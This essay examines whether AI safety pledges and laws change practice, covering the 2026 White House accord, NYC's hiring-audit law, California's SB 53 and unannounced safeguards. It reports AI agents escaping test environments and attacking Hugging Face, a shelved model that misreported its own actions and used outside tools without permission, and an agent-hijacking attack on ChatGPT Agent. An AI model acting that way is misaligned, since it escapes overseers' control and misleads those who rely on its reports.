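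The administration's AI task force set the dates on 3 December, after meeting the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the same day, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

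The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check, which is an odd order. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, noted that nobody had yet fully defined the "critical areas" the controls must monitor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything.

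Selection also makes it hard to tell whether the accord changed what companies do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to, when they signed. Two weeks earlier, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) had reported that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI was backing a bill to require embedded evaluators. OpenAI's board has also had a safety committee since 2024, so if OpenAI reports in January that such a committee has met, the accord may not have changed anything.

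Anyone who wants to know in 2028 whether the accord mattered will need a record of what AI companies were doing before it. Companies, journalists and researchers can still compile one, because people remember September and the relevant contracts and staff lists still exist.

| Commitment | What to record from before 29 September 2026 | What would later suggest a change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Which models the company monitored, and whether a monitor could stop a run | Coverage of models or risks that it had not monitored |
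| Internal team | Existing safety teams, their size, and their power to delay a release | New staff or powers, not just a new name |
| Outside auditor | Contracts with evaluators, and the access each one had | A first contract, or access that earlier evaluators had lacked |
| Board committee | Existing committees, their members and their meetings | Problems fixed because the committee insisted |

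The record should include a company's plans as well as its practices, since the company may have been about to hire an auditor even without the pledge. Dated budgets and job advertisements would show such plans more reliably than executives' explanations two years later.

A study of the accord's effects should also cover companies that did not sign. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company joined the accord. Both had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges, so they resemble the signatories more than most companies do. They and the signatories face the same news about models breaking into outside systems and the same prospect of new laws. If Microsoft and Amazon also hire auditors over the winter, those shared pressures may explain the hiring better than the accord does, although the accord could have influenced them by setting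 an expectation for the whole industry. With only two companies for comparison, the details of each case will matter more than any average.

The deadlines may provide a clue, as the Paris summit did for safety frameworks. If several companies that had never used an outside auditor all hire one in the last week of December, the accord probably affected at least the timing. To find out whether outside auditing became a practice, a researcher would have to check a year later whether the auditors still had access, what they had found, and whether the companies had fixed it.

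## Whether AI laws change practice without enforcement

Laws carry penalties, unlike pledges such as the 2026 White House accord. But officials do not always impose the penalties, and governments sometimes postpone or repeal an AI rule after being praised for it. A legislature deserves credit for what its law led organizations to do, which can be more or less than the law required.

### How organizations answer a vague law

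The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but gives them little guidance on how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that such laws leave organizations to work out for themselves what compliance means, especially if enforcement is weak. Employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written rules.

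Her 2016 book *Working Law* describes how these signs can change the law itself:

1. A legislature passes a law with broad wording.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret it for employers, often stressing the risk of lawsuits, and recommend policies and complaint procedures as protection.
3. Employers copy these structures from one another until every respectable organization seems to have them.
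4. Managers recast legal problems as management problems, so a complaint about discrimination may become a complaint about a difficult boss.
5. Employees who trust the structures take their complaints there instead of to court. If they do sue, the employer points to its policies in its defense.
6. Judges accept the existence of the structures as evidence of compliance without checking whether they work.

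Edelman called the result "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law comes to reflect the habits of the organizations it regulates. Meyer and Rowan had already described organizations that adopt structures to look legitimate. Edelman added that courts may then treat those structures as what the law required all along.

She and her colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 study of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' structures, and they deferred most when plaintiffs had little power. The Supreme Court gave such structures a formal role in 1998, when it allowed employers to defend against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. A policy and a complaint procedure help show this.

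Some of the structures employers create in response to vague laws do work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Broader gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for progress, through committees, dedicated staff or affirmative action plans. If a vague law leads employers to adopt both measures, the legislature deserves credit for both, though only assigning responsibility seems to have served the law's purpose.

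### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, has the features Edelman described. Since July 2023, it has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The law does not forbid using a tool that turns out to be biased.

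Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. The rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

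In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They searched in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
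| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain why we cannot conclude from the figures that about 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. It may have notified applicants by email or post, or published the documents somewhere the students did not find. Only some of these are violations.

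The researchers coined the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously favorable. An audit reports an impact ratio, which compares the rate at which a tool selects members of one group with the rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. In American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

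Those clients may have made a sensible calculation. The researchers estimate that the fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day would come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential noncompliance among 32 companies for which the department had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx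 (2025) reported that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The city council has a strong claim to credit for the 18 published audits, since few employers would have published their impact ratios without the law. Nobody can tell whether hiring became fairer, so the council has no demonstrated claim to credit for that. Better enforcement could expose an employer that hides its audit, but it could not compel an audit from an employer that gives a tool's score slightly less weight than the interview, because that employer is following the rules as written. Covering such employers would require rewording the rules, and whoever did that would deserve much of the credit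 for the audits that followed.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

Federal agencies might seem more likely than private employers to follow AI rules because they are part of the government that made the rules. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in 2019 and another on trustworthy government use of AI in December 2020. Congress passed the AI in Government Act later that month. Among other things, the two orders and the act required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and plans for regulating AI.

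In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University broke the two orders and the act into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that officials had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. They then checked up to 220 agencies individually for compliance with the transparency requirements. Nearly half had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. An earlier version of the study reported that 88% of the agencies examined had not published the required plan describing their authority to regulate AI.

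Agencies may have met some requirements without publishing the evidence, but that can't be true of the missing inventories, because agencies were required to publish them. Lawrence and colleagues saw the results as a sign of weak state capacity, meaning the government's ability to carry out its own policies. They did not find that agencies were faking compliance.

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found some improvement. Twenty of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had gaps or errors. The White House budget office had also not issued the guidance on buying and using AI that the 2020 act required by 2021. It did so in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

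By the end of 2024, agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses. Part of the increase must reflect growing use of AI, so the increase is not a clean measure of compliance. Others had also intervened. Congress had written the inventories into a second statute in December 2022, researchers and auditors had named the agencies that fell short, and the budget office had finally explained what it wanted. The original texts deserve some credit for the better inventories, since everyone who followed was asking agencies to do what those texts already required, but less credit than someone reading the orders in 2020 would have given them.

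### When a company writes its own legal duties

Under California's SB 53, large developers mostly write their own instructions, whereas the federal agencies had to follow instructions written by someone else. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a safety framework has to cover certain topics, such as how the company checks for catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

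This solves part of Edelman's problem, because the company supplies the definition of adequate testing that a vague law leaves out. But companies also choose how clearly to write their frameworks, and they may revise them as long as they publish and justify the changes.

The first dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered extra safeguards against misalignment under the framework. OpenAI replied that a model needs the safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI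 called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in every category, with different safeguards for each tier.

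Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI did not mention the tiers in its next system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. These cards were for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

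OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how the company's practices matched specific regulations. OpenAI had tested the models under the older framework and had given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability.

This is a reasonable answer for hacking, where the public got a rating under another name. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve this purpose. If OpenAI did assess loss of control under its new framework, one would expect a published summary of the results.

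California's legislators deserve some credit for OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI said it was responding to SB 53, according to CIO Dive. Officials in Brussels deserve some too, because OpenAI also cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers to define risk tiers and names the same four categories as the framework. The framework also uses the European term "systemic risk", whereas SB 53 refers to "catastrophic risk". The tiers in dispute therefore seem to come largely from Europe, although the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law. Neither California nor the EU can yet be credited with getting OpenAI to assign tiers to any of the three models.

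California has acted against OpenAI, but over a different matter. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September as part of a formal investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

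### When a safety claim becomes a deception claim

Bonta's case shows another way a company can be held to its public statements. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court agrees that the assurances were misleading, OpenAI could be liable for them even though no AI law required it to make them.

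OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

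Federal law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in any industry. Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC asks whether a claim or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that tells a business customer that agents run in an "isolated" environment could therefore have to substantiate that claim. An instruction telling a model that it has no internet access is not advertising, so the false prompts in Anthropic's hacking tests would not count by themselves.

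On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Officials said the inquiry had begun in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency has not said which products it is examining or whether it is pursuing deception. It could instead argue that the companies acted unfairly, but it would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

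State suits have gone further, though most concern chatbots' effects on users. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California sued in November, according to Boone. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Florida's suit, filed in June according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT while knowing the danger it posed. These cases could make companies more careful about what they say, but they are not evidence that anyone is enforcing safety frameworks.

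A company that fears being sued under deception law over its promises can make fewer of them or use vaguer language. SB 53 partly corrects this weakness by requiring large developers to publish a framework and banning materially false statements about whether they are following it. A state can then use either law to punish a company for misleading the public.

Officials can also use older laws to enforce a new one that has no enforcement provision. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, has no such provision, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

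If a court orders OpenAI to isolate its test machines properly, and the order rests on the statutes in the caption, which are much older than modern AI, SB 53's drafters will deserve little credit for the improvement. Most of it would go to Bonta's office, to Hugging Face, which told OpenAI about the attack, and to the legislators who wrote laws broad enough for a later official to apply to a new technology. A determined attorney general can use broad wording to bring a company under a law, although such wording also let New York's employers decide that Local Law 144 did not cover them.

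### Laws that do not bind yet, or no longer bind

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Many descriptions of it emphasize its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These duties require companies to manage the systems' risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee them. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

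No company will be legally required to carry out the high-risk duties until more than three years after the act became law, so anyone who counted them as safeguards in 2024 was counting requirements that did not yet apply. The act may still have had an effect. A bank that expected to comply in August 2026 would have needed to list its AI systems and begin testing them well before then, and it may have kept the tests after the delay. European legislators deserve credit for any such preparations, but not for tests that companies have put off until 2027.

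President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and it applied almost at once. It required developers to report to the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have made such reports routine, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

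Most of the instructions in Biden's order were for federal agencies. In October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed more than a hundred required actions on schedule. That was the administration's own count, but it contrasts sharply with agencies' record under the 2019 and 2020 orders. Biden's order set many short deadlines and assigned senior White House staff to follow up, which suggests that agencies can carry out AI rules if someone keeps checking on their progress.

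Some results of Biden's AI order outlasted it. The Commerce Department had created the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its mission in 2025, but kept it as the government's point of contact for testing AI models. It also kept the requirement for agencies to have a chief AI officer. Biden's order deserves some credit for both, but each year that officials choose to keep them, those officials deserve more of the credit. The order deserves no credit for regular reports from developers, because developers never had to file them.

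### Change that comes before enforcement

A weakly enforced law can still change practice more than its compliance record shows. Companies have to plan ahead, and many employ lawyers to assess the risk of penalties that no official has yet imposed. A customer may also ask a supplier for proof of compliance.

New York City's Local Law 144 seems to have changed some employers' practice without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding hiring tools altogether because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One of the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply, but still used them elsewhere.

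An employer like that has nothing to audit, so the study counts it among the hundreds with no published audit. Counting audits therefore misses some of the law's effect. That effect may not serve the law's purpose of fairer hiring, because a recruiter who reads résumés without software may be more biased than the tool was, and no law requires employers to measure that.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law would unconstitutionally force it to reveal trade secrets. The attorney general had not begun to enforce the law when the Institute for Law & AI wrote about the case. The lawsuit suggests that xAI took the threat of enforcement seriously, since a company has little reason to pay to challenge a law it expects to ignore without consequences. It doesn't show that xAI changed what it disclosed.

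Comparing what the same employer does in places with and without the law would provide stronger evidence. Suppose a group of employers used screening tools for 60% of their New York City jobs before Local Law 144 and 45% afterward, while their use for jobs in other cities rose from 60% to 65%. If use in New York would otherwise have risen as much as it did elsewhere, the law reduced it by 20 percentage points. Some employers may have dropped the tools everywhere because running two hiring systems is expensive, and the comparison would then understate the effect. Adding employers with no jobs in New York would help reveal this.

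A drop that began after the city council passed the law in 2021 but before it took effect in July 2023 would also suggest that employers were preparing for the law. The city postponed the start twice, which allows a stronger test. If employers suspended their tools before each expected date and brought them back after each postponement, their behavior would be hard to explain without the law.

Researchers could do the same with the EU's delay. Some companies were presumably paying for bias tests and compliance staff in the first half of 2026. If they cut that spending after the amendment and restore it in late 2027, the deadline was the reason for the work, and the legislators who moved it are responsible for the gap. If the spending continued throughout, something other than the deadline was probably sustaining it by then, even if it began because of the AI Act.

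## How to credit safeguards that were never announced

An *unannounced practice* is a safeguard that no public text commits its operator to, or one that its operator disclosed only later. For example, a company that kept testing its systems for bias after the EU postponed its deadline might have no reason to tell anyone. Anyone who scores only texts will miss such safeguards, as SaferAI did by design when it graded only what companies had written in their frameworks. People who credit operational change want to include them but have to find them first. Research on other industries suggests that unannounced practices are fairly common, and that organizations have several reasons to keep quiet about practices that seem to reflect well on them.

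### Why organizations keep quiet

A written policy is harder to drop than a habit, so an organization that wants to stay free to stop a practice has a reason not to put it in writing. The usual theory of decoupling assumes that outsiders cannot look inside an organization. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) argues that when outsiders can, organizations may carry out a practice but avoid the formal policies that would support it. This keeps expectations low and lets them change or abandon the practice later.

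Desai used data from a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies to test the idea on community policing, in which officers work with residents to prevent crime.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Agencies that use community policing more often are likelier to develop formal policies on it | Supported |
| This link is weaker where agencies face competing pressures | Supported |
| Powerful stakeholders push agencies to adopt policies faster as the practice becomes common | Not supported |

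Because practice and policy usually go together, a missing policy is some evidence of a missing practice. That evidence is weakest when different groups want different things from an organization, as they do with most AI developers. Desai attributes this to such agencies' need for flexibility. They may also find it harder to agree on wording, which would produce the same pattern without anyone planning it. The failed prediction suggests that campaigners may not be able to turn a practice into a policy through influence alone.

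SB 53 gives AI companies a stronger reason to avoid commitments, because it fines them for violating their frameworks but not for dropping a test that the framework never mentioned. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to run a new test for a year before promising it. Companies may also keep results private because they fear lawsuits, which may be why the employers who paid for audits of their hiring software declined to publish them.

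Security is a more respectable motive for not announcing a safeguard. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), detailed public reports on a developer are more likely than summaries to expose vulnerabilities and sensitive information about internal systems. A precise description of a filter can help someone get around it. Companies also have reason to stay silent about a flaw until they have fixed it. In 2025 the security firm Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that put users' Gmail data at risk. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) appeared on 18 September.

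Other organizations worry about how their audience will react. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) studied 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District that held an environmental certificate. Auditors had visited each business to check its practices. Of the 1,389 statements collected from these audits, only 407 (about 30%) appeared on the businesses' websites. Five-star businesses published 40% of their practices, and three-star businesses published 12%.

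Owners told the researchers that a heavy environmental message might put guests off or make them expect lower quality. One was happy to try new green practices but not to publicize them, because few people look for green holidays. Font and colleagues concluded that silence also protected the businesses from accusations of hypocrisy by cynical customers. If a guesthouse advertises its solar panels, people may ask about the guests who fly in. An AI company faces the same problem when it advertises one safeguard but lacks others.

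The 30% figure is not a rate for businesses in general. These owners were probably keener than most, since many others had left the scheme when the park stopped subsidizing it. Some of these owners may have thought recycling was too ordinary to mention, and others may have told guests in person.

### Undue modesty in numbers

Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, measured understatement more precisely. They studied 54 American electric utilities from 1995 to 2003, with 396 yearly observations in all. The utilities reported cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government registry with loose rules. They also had to file certified records of the fuel they burned, from which Kim and Lyon could calculate what their emissions had really been. For each utility and year, the researchers computed

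*(reported cut − actual cut) ÷ reported cut*

A utility that cut 80 tons but reported 100 would score +20%, and one that cut 100 but reported 80 would score −25%. Kim and Lyon called underreporting "undue modesty", or brownwashing. Many reports were close to the truth, but many overstated the cuts and many understated them.

Growing utilities tended to exaggerate their emissions cuts, which Kim and Lyon attribute to the utilities' need for permits and regulators' goodwill. Utilities in deregulated markets, where the state no longer guaranteed investors a fair return, tended to understate their cuts, and more so when profits fell, probably because cutting emissions costs money. Kim and Lyon cite earlier studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary cuts. Westphal and Zajac, by contrast, found that investors rewarded companies for announcing incentive plans,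 including plans the companies never used. Whether an organization boasts or keeps quiet seems to depend on what its most important audience wants to hear.

Outside scrutiny reduced both overstatement and understatement in reports. Kim and Lyon estimated that a $1 billion fall in profits led to 188% more understatement in a deregulated state with no members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and 133% more in one with average membership, although the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak.

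Kim and Lyon found no significant effect from letting a utility report individual projects instead of its whole footprint, a choice in the registry's rules that could account for some of the modesty. If their explanation is right, an AI developer whose investors are impatient for new products may prefer not to publicize a test that delayed one.

### What the 86% figure measures

Unannounced safeguards make it harder to study whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

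| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0%) |

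Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues counted a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, as a response only if it was "publicly documented by the company with explicit attribution". A company could therefore fix a problem completely and still count as not having responded, so the 86% doesn't show that AI companies ignore most of the dangers that outsiders report.

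| What the company did about a finding | Counted as a response? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Fixed the problem and told nobody | No |
| Fixed it and told only the evaluator | No |
| Announced the fix without mentioning the evaluation | No |
| Announced a measure too small for the risk | No |
| Announced a specific, proportionate fix and credited the evaluation | Yes |

Only the 25 remaining findings, or 14%, had a response that met the definition. Companies may have acted on anywhere from 25 to all 179. If they had silently fixed half of the other 154, for example, they would have acted on 102, or 57%.

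The sample may also make companies look less responsive than they are. It consists of published findings, so it leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and companies fixed without either publishing anything. But companies often benefit from announcing that they have fixed a serious flaw, so in some of the 154 cases where they said nothing, they probably did nothing. The study cannot show how many.

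The figure supports Casper and colleagues' narrower conclusion that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. Anyone using public records to credit evaluators will find a documented result for only about one in seven significant findings. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modeled on oversight in industries such as aviation, drugs and finance. If companies had to answer every serious finding, a missing answer would be much better evidence of inaction than it is now.

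### Safeguards that came to light later

A 2025 case shows how an unannounced fix can later be documented. In July, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, their attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in.

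OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The post also says that Britain's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers. It had described some testing of its biological safeguards in earlier safety reports, so not all of this was new in September.

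Suppose OpenAI had published nothing about the two agent flaws before 12 September. Under Casper and colleagues' definition, there would have been no response on 11 September and one on 12 September, even though users were equally safe on both days.

CAISI found flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and OpenAI fixed them, so both deserve credit for the fix. OpenAI's voluntary agreement with the US institute also deserves some credit, because it helped bring the testers in.

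Pauses can also go unnoticed. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI had stopped training new models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly. Anyone who followed only OpenAI's weakened pledge to pause would have missed this. However, this was not the pause OpenAI had promised, because it came after an accident and the pledge was meant to prevent one.

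The clearest case of a hidden decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

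Jain spoke on the record, so OpenAI was not trying to hide the decision. It had also volunteered an earlier slowdown, telling Axios in August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model and that it would expand testing and pause some internal work (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But a model that never launches leaves outsiders with no product to examine. If neither OpenAI nor a reporter had mentioned GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would probably have noticed only a slightly longer wait for the next model.

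One canceled launch does not yet amount to an operational practice of testing a model's alignment and letting a bad result stop its release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published the same month, OpenAI described a similar check that could block a model from internal use. The cancellation is good evidence that a bad result can also stop a launch, at least when the company has just had a summer of embarrassing incidents. Much of the credit should go to the researchers who raised the concerns and the executives who accepted them.

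Governments can also leave safeguards unannounced. The Trump administration's framework for testing AI models is still largely secret. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project led officials to release 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration has also declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a developer tests a model because officials privately asked it to, outsiders will give the developer credit that partly belongs to those officials.

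### How silence misdirects credit

When a company discloses a safeguard long after adopting it, the safeguard can look like a result of whatever prompted the disclosure. For example, if a company had been running a test for two years without mentioning it, the first public record of the test might be the framework that SB 53 required the company to publish. The law would seem to have created the test, though it created only the disclosure. The law may still deserve credit later if it keeps the test going or leads other companies to adopt it.

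The same mistake can inflate the effect of a pledge. In the earlier example, ten invented companies pledged to allow outside testing. Five already allowed it, and two started because of the pledge. If the first five had not disclosed their testing until after they signed, public records would show an increase from zero companies to seven. A researcher who compared the records from before and after the pledge would credit it with changing the practice of seven companies instead of two.

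When a developer doesn't announce a safeguard, another company may also get the credit for it. Suppose one developer quietly introduces a check in 2024, a rival announces the same check in 2025, and a third company copies the rival in 2026. Most people would credit the rival with the idea, but the first developer has the better claim to have started the practice, and it deserves credit for protecting its own users since 2024. The rival deserves credit for the third company's check, because nobody could have copied the first developer's unannounced one.

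Outside evaluators stand to lose the most when unannounced safeguards get no credit, because they usually contribute by sending a private message that leads someone else to act. If OpenAI had fixed the agent flaws without publishing anything, CAISI's work in July would have appeared to change nothing. A foundation or legislature that read the 86% figure as a failure rate might cut funding for evaluations that had led to unannounced fixes.

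Crediting evaluators with every later improvement would be too generous, because a company may have found the same flaw itself or may have been replacing the faulty system anyway. Evaluators can protect their claim by keeping a dated copy of each report and publishing it once the company has fixed the problem. That would at least show whether the report came before the fix.

### Whether silence should cost credit

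Some people would still withhold credit for unannounced safeguards because nobody can check them. Outsiders already lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' public claims about safety are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They have even less evidence about a practice that a company has never described. If undisclosed tests earned credit, any company facing criticism could claim to have run some, as an adviser to xAI did when the company released Grok 4 without publishing results.

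Other companies can't learn from a practice they have never heard of. The Conversation's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025) warns that such silence can weaken the wider discussion of sustainability and make businesses miss the chance to bring about social change. Anthropic believes its safety policy influenced other developers, which could not have happened if the policy had been secret.

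No one can rely on an unannounced safeguard either, because the developer can end it without announcing that. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot plan around a test that its supplier may drop next month.

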